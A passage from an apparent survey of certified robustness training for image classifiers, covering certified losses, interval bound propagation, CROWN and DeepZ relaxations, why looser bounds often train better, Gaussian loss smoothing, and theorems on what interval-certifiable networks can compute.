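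Rounding probably has little effect on the published rankings of networks that were not designed to deceive a certifier. Murray found no false certificates for test images at the usual radii, and Jia and Rinard had to place their images almost exactly at the edge of provable robustness to produce them. But allowing for rounding can introduce its own bias. In a test on particle-physics data, Murray varied the width of a network from 128 to 1,024 neurons per layer. When the certifier ignored rounding, the certified share stayed near 82.5%. Allowing for rounding lowered that share by 0.42 percentage points for the narrowest network and 5.93 for the widest, so a comparison that used this certifier would favour narrow networks.

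Certificates for wrong answers on heavily altered images do not invalidate a ranking of defences if the ranking covers only changes within the radius around the original test images. Such a ranking gives no reason to expect the same order under larger changes, even ones that people would not notice.

Refusal attacks matter when a defence will run alongside a certifier. Two defences with the same certified accuracy at radius ε can differ greatly in how easily an attacker can cause refusals. Certified accuracy at 2ε is a useful second measure because an input that is robust at 2ε remains robust at ε after any change of size up to ε, so a complete certifier with enough time would still certify it. This measure does not cover backdoor triggers that change the image by more than ε.

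## Training on a certifier's bound

Ordinary and adversarial training do nothing to keep a certifier's bounds tight, so certifiers fail to certify many networks that resist attacks. Certified training computes the loss from those bounds. A certifier's lower bound on the margin equals the true smallest margin minus the looseness of the bound. Training can therefore raise the bound either by making the network more robust or by making it easier to analyse.

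### From bounds to a loss

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, depends only on margins. Let mᵢ be the logit of the correct class y minus the logit of a wrong class i. With the sum running over all wrong classes,

L(f(x), y) = ln(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ))

Each term shrinks as its margin grows. For every wrong class, a certifier supplies a number zᵢ such that mᵢ never falls below zᵢ within the radius. Replacing the margins with these numbers can only raise the loss, so

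max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x′), y) ≤ ln(1 + Σ exp(−zᵢ))

The right-hand side is the certified loss. Papers usually write it as L(−z, y), because it is the cross-entropy of a network whose logits are 0 for the correct class and −zᵢ for each wrong class. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, proved the inequality for any loss that depends only on differences between logits and never falls when a wrong class's logit rises relative to the correct one's. If the loss counts mistakes, the bound becomes the certified error, which is 100% minus the certified accuracy.

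The picture of a cat has logits 4.1 for cat, 2.6 for dog and −0.3 for truck. Its margins are 1.5 and 4.4, so its clean loss is ln(1 + 0.223 + 0.012) = 0.21. If a certifier proves that the margins stay above −0.5 and 2.0 within the radius, the certified loss is ln(1 + 1.649 + 0.135) = 1.02. If PGD also finds an image within the radius whose margins are 0.4 and 3.6, the adversarial loss is 0.53. The true worst-case loss then lies between 0.53 and 1.02.

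The certified loss can exceed the true worst-case loss even if every zᵢ is exact. The margin of "cat" over "dog" may be smallest at one point in the region and the margin of "cat" over "truck" at another, but the certified loss combines both minima as if one image produced them.

A certified loss below ln 2 (about 0.69) on an image certifies that image, because the exponentials then add up to less than 1, so every zᵢ must be positive. Like any certificate, it covers only that image, so a low loss on the training set does not certify test images.

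### How gradients pass through the bounds

Interval and linear bounds consist of additions, multiplications and comparisons involving the network's weights, so standard software can differentiate the certified loss with respect to those weights, as it does an ordinary loss. In the cat example, the certified loss falls by 0.59 per unit of increase in the bound for "dog" and by 0.05 per unit for "truck", so training mostly raises the bound for the class that is closest to winning. Exact methods are far too slow for training because, as Raghunathan and colleagues pointed out, they would need a new search at every step.

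For a linear classifier, the lower bound on the margin is m − ε‖w‖₁. Its gradient is the gradient of the ordinary margin minus ε times the sign of each weight, so training pulls every weight towards zero by an extra ε. For weights (2, −1, 0.5) and input (0.6, 0.3, 0.4) with label +1, the gradient of the ordinary margin is (0.6, 0.3, 0.4), and the gradient of the lower bound at a radius of 0.1 is (0.5, 0.4, 0.3).

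In deeper networks, part of the gradient tightens the bounds. Network A, whose margin is 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), has a true smallest margin of 0.5, but interval bound propagation (IBP) gives −0.5. The network has four weights of size 1, two before the ReLUs and two after them. Gradient steps on the interval bound shrink all four equally. At a size of 0.8, each ReLU term contributes at most 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the interval bound rises to 1.5 − 1.28 = 0.22 and IBP certifies the network. The true smallest margin rises less, from 0.5 to 0.86.

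With two classes, this change lowers the certified loss from 0.97 to 0.59 and the true worst-case loss from 0.47 to 0.35. About two thirds of the drop in certified loss therefore comes from tighter bounds.

### Upper bounds and lower bounds

Adversarial training minimises the loss at the worst point an attack finds, which is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Raghunathan and colleagues argued that this is risky because the training loss is too low wherever the attack works badly, so training can settle on weights that defeat the attack without removing the adversarial examples. Minimising an upper bound instead tends to move training away from weights where the bound is loose, because the training loss there is too high.

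Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) write in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that minimising an upper bound guarantees minimising the worst-case loss. This claim is too strong, because the weights that minimise the upper bound, or certified loss, need not minimise the worst-case loss itself. A network with a slightly higher worst-case loss but much tighter bounds can have a lower certified loss.

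### From semidefinite programs to intervals

Raghunathan and colleagues were among the first to train on a certificate. A change of size ε can lower the margin by at most ε times the largest L1 norm of the margin's gradient anywhere in the region, so they bounded that norm. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the gradient depends on the input only through which neurons are on. They let each neuron's slope take any value from 0 to 1, whatever the input, and used semidefinite programming to bound the norm over all combinations of slopes. This gives one bound for each pair of classes, which holds for every image.

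They added these numbers to the ordinary loss as a penalty. Solving a semidefinite program at every step would have been slow, so they trained extra variables together with the weights. Any values of these variables give a valid bound, so the network had a certificate at every stage of training. Ten digits make 45 pairs of classes, and each pair needs the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. To save time, they updated only nine pairs per step. They did not report how much computation this took compared with ordinary training. The network with the 35% certified error had 500 hidden neurons and a 4.2% error on clean MNIST images.

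Wong and Kolter handled deeper networks at about the same time, starting from the linear program that encloses each unstable ReLU in a triangle. Every linear program has a dual, a second problem whose allowed solutions each give a valid bound on the first. Wong and Kolter chose one solution by a fixed rule, which amounts to enclosing each ReLU between two parallel lines, as DeepZ does. A single backward pass through a slightly modified network then gives the bound on the margin.

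The slow part is finding the range of every hidden neuron, which requires a separate pass for each input pixel and each unstable neuron. Training a small convolutional MNIST network took five hours, between 100 and 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. At a radius of 0.1, the network had a clean error of 1.80%, an error under PGD of 4.11% and a certified error of 5.82%. The same network with ordinary training had a clean error of 1.07% and an error under PGD of 81.68%.

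Wong and Kolter also trained a network with Raghunathan and colleagues' architecture, which allowed a direct comparison at radius 0.1.

| Bound used in training | Error under PGD | Certified error, semidefinite bound | Certified error, linear-program bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Linear program | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Each network's certifier can certify almost no robustness for the other network, because each training method adapted its network to one particular certifier. The first network's true error is between 15% and 35% and the second's is between 22% and 26%, so either could be the more robust.

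In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) made the dual bound faster to compute. The bound contains sums of absolute values, and computing them exactly takes many passes through the network, so the number of operations grows with the square of the number of hidden neurons. They instead estimated each sum by multiplying the quantities by a few random vectors drawn from a Cauchy distribution and taking the median of the absolute results. The number of operations then grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. An estimate may fall on the wrong side of the true bound, which is acceptable in training but not in a certificate. They also chained several networks into a cascade, which lowered the certified error but raised the clean error.

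In 2018, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev introduced DiffAI, which extended abstract interpretation, the framework behind AI2, to training. It passes boxes or zonotopes through the network during training and computes the loss from the output shapes. Zhang and colleagues credit it with scaling to much larger networks than the semidefinite method could handle. DiffAI normalised its images differently from the other methods, so its radii do not match theirs and its certified errors are not directly comparable.

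Boxes are the intervals used in interval bound propagation (IBP). Wong and Kolter had concluded that such intervals were of no particular use for robust classification. In one random network with four hidden layers, they found interval bounds of −11.68 and 13.47 for an output that varied only from 1.81 to 1.85. Their conclusion was fair for an untrained network, but *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) showed that training can adapt a network so that its interval bounds fit its actual outputs more closely.

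For a network trained with IBP on MNIST at radius 0.3, intervals alone gave a certified error of 8.21%, and an exact mixed-integer programming (MIP) solver lowered it only to 8.05%. The gap was larger on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, where intervals gave 55.88% and the solver gave 49.98%. Gowal and colleagues also trained a network on ImageNet, with images reduced to 64×64 pixels and sorted into 1,000 classes. Its certified error at radius 1/255 was 93.87%, compared with 99.9% for a classifier that always gives the same answer. This was the first certified result on ImageNet better than a constant answer, though the network misclassified 84.04% of clean images.

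IBP also takes little time per epoch (one pass through the training set). On a small MNIST network, an epoch took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with adversarial training that used seven PGD steps, and two minutes with Wong and colleagues' method. But a full IBP run could still be long. For CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues trained for 3,200 epochs on 32 of Google's TPU processors. A run of 350 epochs with smaller batches had a certified error of 71.70% at 8/255, compared with 67.96% for the long run.

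CROWN-IBP, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN's linear bounds only for the final margins. This avoids back-substitution for every hidden neuron. The loss uses a weighted average of two lower bounds,

z = (1 − β)·z_IBP + β·z_CROWN-IBP

where β lies between 0 and 1. Any such average is also a valid lower bound. Training usually starts with the linear bounds, which are tighter at that stage, and shifts to pure intervals. The cost still grows with the number of classes, since each wrong class needs its own bound. Mao and colleagues used a later version that bounds the loss directly and removes this factor, because they could not otherwise have trained on the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet.

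The certified errors in the table come from the original papers, except those for single networks trained with random projections, which come from Gowal and colleagues. They also measured how much computation that method takes.

| Bound used in training | Training time relative to ordinary training | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite | not reported | 35% | – | – | – |
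| Dual of a linear program | 100 to 1,000 times | 5.82% | – | – | – |
| The same, random projections | 80 times | 3.67% | – | 46.11% | 78.22% |
| Intervals (IBP) | 2.3 times | 2.23% | 8.05% | 49.98% | 67.96% |
| CROWN-IBP | not reported | – | 7.02% | 46.03% | 66.94% |

On a small MNIST network, Zhang and colleagues found that CROWN-IBP was eight times faster than the dual bound with random projections. The errors come from different networks and certifiers, so small differences between them mean little. The IBP errors rely on the MIP solver, while the CROWN-IBP errors for MNIST and for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 use intervals alone. When both are measured with intervals, IBP's certified error on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is almost ten percentage points higher than CROWN-IBP's.

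Training on the loosest bound in the table produced better results than training on bounds that take much more computation, at every radius except the smallest on CIFAR-10. This is partly because tighter bounds give a loss that is harder to minimise.

Zhang and colleagues also tested IBP-trained networks with other certifiers. At radius 0.3 on MNIST, one such network had a certified error of 10.68% with interval bounds. The error was 65.26% with CROWN, which is usually much tighter than intervals, and 97.77% with Wong and Kolter's bound. Interval bounds can do better because their lower bound on a ReLU's output is never negative, whereas the lower line in a linear relaxation can drop below zero.

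### Why plain interval training collapses

Training a freshly initialised network with the IBP loss at the full radius usually fails because the intervals are too wide. An affine layer with weights W turns half-widths r into |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Positive and negative weights, which largely cancel in the network's real signals, therefore all add to the interval widths.

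A rough calculation shows how quickly intervals widen in an untrained ReLU network. Suppose a layer has n inputs, each with an interval of half-width r, and its weights are drawn from a zero-mean normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The average absolute weight is about 0.8σ, so each output has a half-width of about 0.8nσr. If the output interval is centred on zero, the ReLU cuts off its negative half, which leaves a half-width of about 0.4nσr. A common initialisation for ReLU networks sets σ to √(2/n), which keeps the activations themselves at a steady size across layers. For n = 512, σ is 0.0625 and the intervals widen almost 13-fold per layer. After five such layers, they are more than 300,000 times their original width.

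When a network is trained at the full radius from the start, the lower bounds on the margins are far below zero, and the quickest way to reduce the loss is to shrink the weights until the output no longer depends on the input. A network that gives all ten classes the same logit has a certified loss of only ln 10, or about 2.3, at any radius. Gowal and colleagues found this kind of failure on MNIST at radius 0.4, where none of the networks they trained this way exceeded 11.35% accuracy. The digit 1 makes up 11.35% of the MNIST test images, so the best of these networks probably classified every image as a 1.

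Their main remedy was to raise the radius ε gradually. At ε = 0 the intervals have no width, so the certified loss equals the ordinary loss. As ε grows, the network can adjust before the bounds become too wide. On MNIST, they trained for 2,000 steps at radius zero, raised the radius evenly over the next 10,000 and continued at the full radius until step 60,000. Wong and Kolter had already needed a milder version of this schedule. Their training got stuck at radius 0.1 from some random starting weights, but it succeeded from all of them when the radius began at 0.05 and reached 0.1 halfway through training.

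Gowal and colleagues also mixed in the clean loss:

loss = κ·L(f(x), y) + (1 − κ)·L(−z, y)

The weight κ starts at 1 and falls to 0.5 or 0 while the radius increases. A larger final κ favours clean accuracy. When κ is above zero, the mixed loss may be lower than the true worst-case loss, but this cannot make a certificate false, because the certifier runs separately on the finished network.

The final training radius can also exceed the test radius. Gowal and colleagues got their best MNIST network for a test radius of 0.1 by training at 0.2, and on CIFAR-10 they trained at a radius 10% larger than the test radius.

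Two smaller changes also helped. The first was to bound each margin directly instead of subtracting separate bounds on the logits. The second was to replace DiffAI's softplus loss, which treats each margin separately, with cross-entropy. On MNIST at radius 0.4, with the gradual schedule already in place, together they lowered the median certified error over ten runs from 30.09% to 24.94% for a small network and from 18.32% to 16.33% for a large one.

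These schedules were long, with half of the 3,200 epochs on CIFAR-10 spent raising the radius. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi and colleagues (2021) shortened them by addressing two faults, exploding bounds and an imbalance between neurons that are on and off. They chose smaller starting weights to stop the interval widths from exploding with depth. In the rough calculation above, the widths stay constant if σ is about 2.5/n, which for 512 inputs is 13 times smaller than the common choice. While the radius was rising, they also added a penalty that controls both the widths and the balance of neuron states.

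The imbalance may arise because turning a neuron off reduces its output interval to zero width, which lowers the certified loss. But a layer in which nearly every neuron is off passes on little information. Shi and colleagues' third remedy, batch normalisation before every ReLU, counters the imbalance. It subtracts each neuron's average over the current batch of images and divides by the standard deviation, which centres the values on zero before a learned shift and rescaling.

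Batch normalisation complicates certified training because the bounds need a fixed average and standard deviation. Developers usually take both from the clean images and use them for the bounds too. Mao and colleagues found two errors in published code. Some programs split a batch into parts to save memory and took the statistics from the parts instead of the whole batch. Others used different statistics for the clean loss and the robust loss in the same step, so the two losses were computed on slightly different networks. Mao and colleagues corrected both errors by computing the statistics once per full batch.

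Current methods based on IBP still use Shi and colleagues' penalty, and developers still have to tune the schedule. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) used an automatic search to choose how long to train at radius zero, how long to spend raising the radius, how far beyond the test radius to raise it and how strongly to apply the penalty. For methods that use κ, they also used the search to choose the first and last values of κ.

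### What the loss does to weights and neurons

Certified training has produced networks with sparse convolutional filters. In Wong and Kolter's network, most of the filter weights were close to zero, and some filters were entirely zero. They attribute this to the term in their bound that multiplies ε by a sum of absolute values, much like the term ε‖w‖₁ for a linear classifier. Gowal and colleagues found similarly sparse filters after IBP training on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The sparsest MNIST filters came from Wong and colleagues' method.

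A network with sparse filters can still have some large weights. Zhang and colleagues followed one layer of a small MNIST network while they raised the radius from 0 to 0.3. They measured the largest sum of absolute weights leading into any one neuron, which is the largest factor by which the layer can widen an interval. With Wong and colleagues' method, this sum stayed flat until the radius reached about 0.2, then began to fall as the certified error rose steeply. With CROWN-IBP, the sum grew throughout and the certified error rose much less.

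Zhang and colleagues suspect that the linear relaxation restricts the network too much at large radii. Weights can grow while the certified loss stays low. If all the lower bounds on the margins are positive, doubling the output layer's weights and constants doubles the bounds and lowers the loss. While the bounds are negative, the same doubling raises the loss, so training favours smaller weights.

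The change in the neurons is more consistent. In Wong and Kolter's MNIST network, only a small share of neurons in each of the three hidden layers were unstable. For a typical image, more than half the neurons in the first layer and about 90% in the third were off throughout the allowed region. Having few unstable neurons makes the network easier to certify and speeds up training with their method. Mao and colleagues also found sparser activations in networks trained for certification.

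All this limits what a network of a given size can represent. Gowal and colleagues concluded that the limit is severe under IBP and that larger networks are therefore often preferable. On MNIST at radius 0.4, the certified error of their large network was about two thirds that of their small one. But larger networks also start training with wider intervals, which was the main reason the group gave for raising the radius so carefully.

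## Why looser bounds often train better networks

Training on the loose bounds of IBP often produces higher certified accuracy than training on tighter ones, a result researchers call the paradox of certified training. IBP remains central to the field, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as the core of all recent leading methods. The usual explanation for the paradox is that tighter bounds produce a loss that gradient descent optimises poorly. Experiments support much of this, but there are exceptions at small radii and in the L2 norm. Another advantage of IBP is that training can make its bounds almost exact.

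### The same network trained with five relaxations

Jovanović and colleagues trained one convolutional MNIST architecture with five relaxations at radius 0.3 and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. Two of the relaxations are hybrids. hBox treats affine steps exactly, as a zonotope does, but bounds each unstable ReLU's output by the interval from 0 to u. CROWN-IBP (R) is a form of CROWN-IBP that keeps linear bounds for the final margins throughout training instead of shifting to intervals. Tightness is again the area under the curve of certified share against radius after ordinary training.

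| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

IBP had the highest certified accuracy in five of the six combinations of dataset and architecture tested. The exception was a fully connected network on Fashion MNIST, where CROWN-IBP (R) reached 41.1% and IBP 40.4%.

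A short theorem suggests that the tighter bounds themselves are not to blame. Let C(θ, r) be the certified accuracy of a network with weights θ under relaxation r. If the first relaxation is strictly tighter than the second, then at any radius

max over θ of C(θ, tighter) ≥ max over θ of C(θ, looser)

A perfect optimiser would never do worse with the tighter relaxation than with the looser one. With the best weights for the looser relaxation, the tighter one certifies every image that the looser one does, and its own best weights must do at least as well.

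hBox is provably tighter than IBP, so it would certify at least 86.8% of the images on the IBP-trained network. Training with hBox reached only 83.7%, although weights with a higher score existed. The theorem says less about CROWN, which is tighter than IBP on most networks but not all. On the IBP-trained network that Zhang and colleagues tested, CROWN certified far fewer images than intervals did. The theorem also assumes an optimiser that maximises certified accuracy on the images being scored. Real training lowers a loss on other images, so part of the difference could come from how well the networks generalise.

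### Continuity and sensitivity

Jovanović and colleagues attribute the optimisation trouble to two properties of the loss, continuity and sensitivity. A relaxation is continuous if small changes in the weights never make its bounds jump. Its sensitivity is how complicated the bounds are as a function of the weights.

CROWN is discontinuous because it switches between two lower lines for an unstable ReLU. A network with one weight w and one input x between −1 and 1 is enough to show this:

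y = 1 + ReLU(x + w)

The ReLU's input lies between w − 1 and w + 1, so the neuron is unstable whenever w is between −1 and 1. The true minimum of y is then 1, at x = −1. If w is at most 0, CROWN uses the lower line 0 and gets the correct bound of 1. If w is above 0, it uses the lower line x + w, and the bound becomes 1 + (−1 + w) = w. As w passes zero, the bound drops from 1 to 0, although the true minimum is still 1. IBP gives a bound of 1 on both sides of zero.

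Suppose we train to raise this bound, starting from w = 0.1. The bound is 0.1 and its gradient is +1, so training increases w. Moving w slightly below zero would have raised the bound to 1, but the gradient doesn't reflect this jump. In a large network, such a jump can occur at any ReLU whose range becomes symmetric around zero. hBox jumps at a different point, when an unstable neuron becomes stable and an exact relation replaces the interval. IBP and DeepZ have no jumps.

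DeepZ has high sensitivity because its slope λ = u/(u − l) divides one function of the weights by another, and back-substitution combines many such ratios in each layer. To measure sensitivity, the group moved the first layer's weights a distance δ along the gradient, wrote each bound as a ratio of two polynomials in δ, and took the highest degree that can occur. For three affine layers separated by two ReLU layers, all 100 neurons wide, their formulas give 1 for IBP and hBox, 20,100 for CROWN-IBP (R), and 60,000 for DeepZ and CROWN. The values above 1 are worst-case limits. A high degree allows many local optima where gradient descent can stop, although it does not always make the loss difficult to optimize.

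IBP is the only one of the five relaxations that is both continuous and insensitive, which is consistent with it ranking first. The two properties do not explain the rest of the ranking, because CROWN-IBP (R) has neither and still scored higher than DeepZ, which has one.

A more controlled experiment varied the number of jumps directly. The group first loosened IBP by widening every range before a ReLU by 1 in each direction, and average certified accuracy over four runs was 80.0%. They then varied the widening between 0 and 1 in a sawtooth pattern, which makes the bounds tighter but adds jumps. Certified accuracy rose to 81.8% with few jumps but fell to 57.0% with a thousand times as many. Tighter bounds therefore help training, but enough jumps can cancel the benefit.

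Fixing the faults in an existing relaxation proved difficult. If CROWN always uses the lower line z for unstable neurons, it no longer switches lines when a neuron's input range is symmetric around zero, but its bounds now jump where a neuron turns off. Removing that jump as well makes the relaxation much looser. Both versions trained worse networks than CROWN, and none of the modifications tested did better than IBP.

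### How training tightens interval bounds

Tightness after ordinary training says little about how loose intervals are on a network trained with IBP. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measured this with propagation tightness, τ:

τ = width of the smallest box around the true outputs / width of the IBP box

When τ is 1, IBP is exact. Suppose two hidden neurons both equal x, which lies between −1 and 1, and the output is the first minus half the second, or x/2. The output's true width is 1, but IBP treats the neurons as independent and gives a width of 3, so τ is 1/3. If the output is instead the first plus half the second, both widths are 3 and τ is 1.

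In a two-layer linear network, τ is 1 everywhere only if all paths from any one input to any one output have the same sign. This severely restricts the network. With ten inputs and ten outputs, there are 100 overall effects of an input on an output, but if all weights are nonzero, only 19 of their signs can be chosen freely.

Random starting weights are far from meeting this condition. For a two-layer linear network with 500 hidden neurons, the ratio of the average widths is about 0.056, and it shrinks exponentially as layers are added. Smaller starting weights, which Shi and colleagues used to stop intervals from exploding, do not change τ because they shrink both widths by the same factor.

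Mao and colleagues proved that when a linear network is trained with IBP, a small gradient step on the part of the loss that comes from the radius never lowers τ. The proof makes the strong assumptions that all the outputs have the same tightness and that changes to the weights affect the true widths proportionally much less than the IBP widths.

Experiments on ReLU networks are consistent with this. In a three-layer network on CIFAR-10, IBP training at large radii raised τ to 0.98, while PGD training hardly changed it. The next table shows results for a four-layer network, including results for SABR, which applies intervals to only a small part of the allowed region.

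| Training and CIFAR-10 radius | τ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | – |
| SABR, 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP, 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| SABR, 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP, 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

IBP can therefore be loose at the start of training and nearly exact at the end. This tightness lowers clean accuracy, because the network has to avoid cancellations between positive and negative terms, which intervals bound loosely. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, some of that loss is unnecessary. SABR's network has much looser intervals, but a stronger certifier proves more of its answers robust than it does for the IBP-trained network.

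The same account helps explain why CNN7 is popular. When the group trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP at 2/255, certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers. Extra width continued to help, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and local optima cause the paradox, removing them should let tighter relaxations train better networks. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tested this by replacing the loss at each setting of the weights with its average over random nearby settings:

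L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + n), where n is normal noise with standard deviation σ

They proved that the smoothed loss is continuous and differentiable everywhere, as long as the original loss doesn't grow too fast. In the one-weight example, smoothing the CROWN bound with σ = 0.1 changes its slope at w = 0.1 from +1 to about −1.6, so training would lower w, towards the side where the bound is 1. Too much noise would flatten the loss and erase useful minima as well.

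The group's first method, PGPE, estimates the smoothed gradient from loss values alone. It compares the loss after adding a random change to the weights with the loss after subtracting the same change from the original weights. Each step used 128 such pairs. Some runs took more than a week on eight GPUs, even though the networks had only about 5,000 to 7,000 parameters. The certifier MN-BaB evaluated all the networks, so the differences in their results do not come from certifying each one with its own training relaxation.

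| Dataset and radius | IBP, ordinary gradient | CROWN, ordinary gradient | IBP, smoothed | CROWN, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

With smoothing, CROWN beats IBP in every row. This reversal is partly due to PGPE, which made the IBP networks worse, probably because it is a weak optimiser. CROWN's own gains are better evidence. Smoothing raised its certified accuracy in three of the four settings, with a gain of 7.6 percentage points on MNIST at radius 0.3. Smoothed CROWN also beat ordinary IBP training at the two smaller radii, but not at the larger ones.

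A faster method, RGS, averages ordinary gradients at a few noisy settings of the weights. The group used it to train a five-layer network, CNN5. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified accuracy was 45.36% with IBP, 53.16% with CROWN and 54.91% with CROWN and RGS, so most of the gain over IBP came without smoothing. RGS also cannot reliably detect a jump. In the one-weight example, the average of the gradients is about +0.84, which still points the wrong way. The success of RGS is therefore weaker evidence about discontinuity than the PGPE results.

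At large radii, smoothing was not enough for CROWN to match IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CNN5 reached 25.25% with smoothed CROWN and 29.12% with IBP. Starting smoothed CROWN from the IBP-trained weights gave 29.25%. Balauca and colleagues suspect that larger radii create many more unstable neurons, so networks need IBP's strong restriction to be certifiable at all. They also say it is unknown whether discontinuity, lack of smoothness and sensitivity are the only causes of the paradox.

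### Where tighter relaxations train better

De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) found other exceptions like the CNN5 result at 2/255 when they compared certified training with adversarial training in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for networks trained with Wong and Kolter's bound, which uses the same relaxation as DeepZ, and with two forms of IBP training.

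| Dataset and allowed change | Wong and Kolter's bound | IBP | IBP with short warmup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 2/255 | 57.3% | 47.4% | 52.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 4/255 | 39.1% | 38.6% | 41.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 22.5% | 29.2% | 32.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 36/255 | 55.3% | 32.0% | 15.1% |
| MNIST, L2, 0.75 | 90.0% | 85.5% | 87.6% |

For L∞ changes of 2/255, the CNN5 networks provide evidence that the tighter relaxation also gives higher certified accuracy. Accuracy under attack does not show this.

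The effect of the radius fits the other findings. At small radii few neurons are unstable, so linear relaxations are nearly exact and IBP's restriction brings little benefit. In the three-layer CIFAR-10 network of Mao and colleagues, the high τ from interval training lowered certified accuracy at radii up to 0.005, about 1.3/255, and raised it at radii of 0.01 and above. De Bartolomeis and colleagues also found that more neurons were unstable during training at larger radii, though they could not vary the number of unstable neurons on its own to test whether it was the cause.

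For L2 changes, a likely reason is that the allowed region is a ball but intervals describe a box, so they lose the limit on the total change. If the first layer passed on the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image unchanged, the intervals after it would include changes up to √3,072 (about 55) times as long as the limit.

### What interval-certifiable networks can compute

The experiments leave open whether interval bounds impose a limit that no training method could overcome. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that in one sense they do not. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any tolerance above zero, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds match the function's true range to within that tolerance on every box in the set.

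The result is possible because different networks can compute the same function. For example, one function equals 1 for negative x, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays at 0. For the network ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)), which computes this function, interval bounds give the exact output range, 0 to 1, on inputs from 0 to 1. For another network that computes the same function, Baader and colleagues obtained bounds of 0 and 1.5.

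For any robust network whose margins are bounded away from zero, there is therefore another network with almost the same outputs that IBP can certify. The theorem doesn't bound that network's size or show how to train it. The proof builds the function from small bumps on a grid, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) appears to prove the opposite. It considers three points on a line, −2, 0 and 2, with labels −1, +1 and −1, and proves that no ReLU network of any size can be certified by IBP at all three points for every radius below 1. Such a network would have to output 0 at both −1 and 1, where the regions meet. The IBP bounds would then already include 0 on some interval strictly between −1 and 1, so IBP could not certify the middle point on that interval.

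The two theorems are compatible because the three-point theorem requires certificates at every radius up to the point where the regions touch. At a fixed radius of 0.99 there is a gap between the regions, so the approximation theorem guarantees a suitable network. Benchmarks use one fixed radius, so the three-point theorem does not explain their low certified accuracies, although Mirman and colleagues present it as an explanation.

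Their second theorem does apply at a fixed radius, but only to networks with one hidden layer. It concerns points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels and requires the network to output exactly +1 or −1 at each point. At radius 0.5, intervals cannot certify any such network on nine or more points, even though a network with one hidden layer can classify the points robustly.

Tighter relaxations do have a proven advantage when the bounds must be exact. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows that every convex piecewise linear function of one input, such as |x|, can be represented by a network on which CROWN's bounds are exact. This is not true of IBP, which can come as close as desired but may need a much larger network. The tighter relaxation also did better in training on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where Balauca and colleagues reached 59.34% certified accuracy with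 smoothed CROWN on a network of 1.25 million parameters, compared with 55.99% for IBP on CNN7, which has 17.2 million.

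## Mixing attacks with bounds in the training loss

Training with interval bound propagation (IBP) lowers clean accuracy. Tighter relaxations are one way to avoid this, but most recent methods keep IBP, which gradient descent handles well, and reduce its influence by using an attack to compute the rest of the loss. The mixed loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but on most benchmarks these methods reach the highest certified accuracies for ordinary ReLU networks.

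### Why researchers gave up the upper bound

With intervals, the lower bound on a margin is roughly the margin at the centre of the region, m, minus the half-width of its interval, δ. When this bound is far below zero, the certified loss is close to δ − m. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) uses this split to explain why IBP training over-regularises the network, restricting it more than robustness requires. Narrowing the intervals usually conflicts with raising the margins, and δ tends to dominate the loss because most linear and convolutional layers widen the intervals 10- to 100-fold.

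If δ is 10 and m is 1.5 in a seven-layer ReLU network without bias terms, shrinking every weight by 1% multiplies both by 0.99⁷, or about 0.93. The loss falls by 0.58, even though the margin shrinks too.

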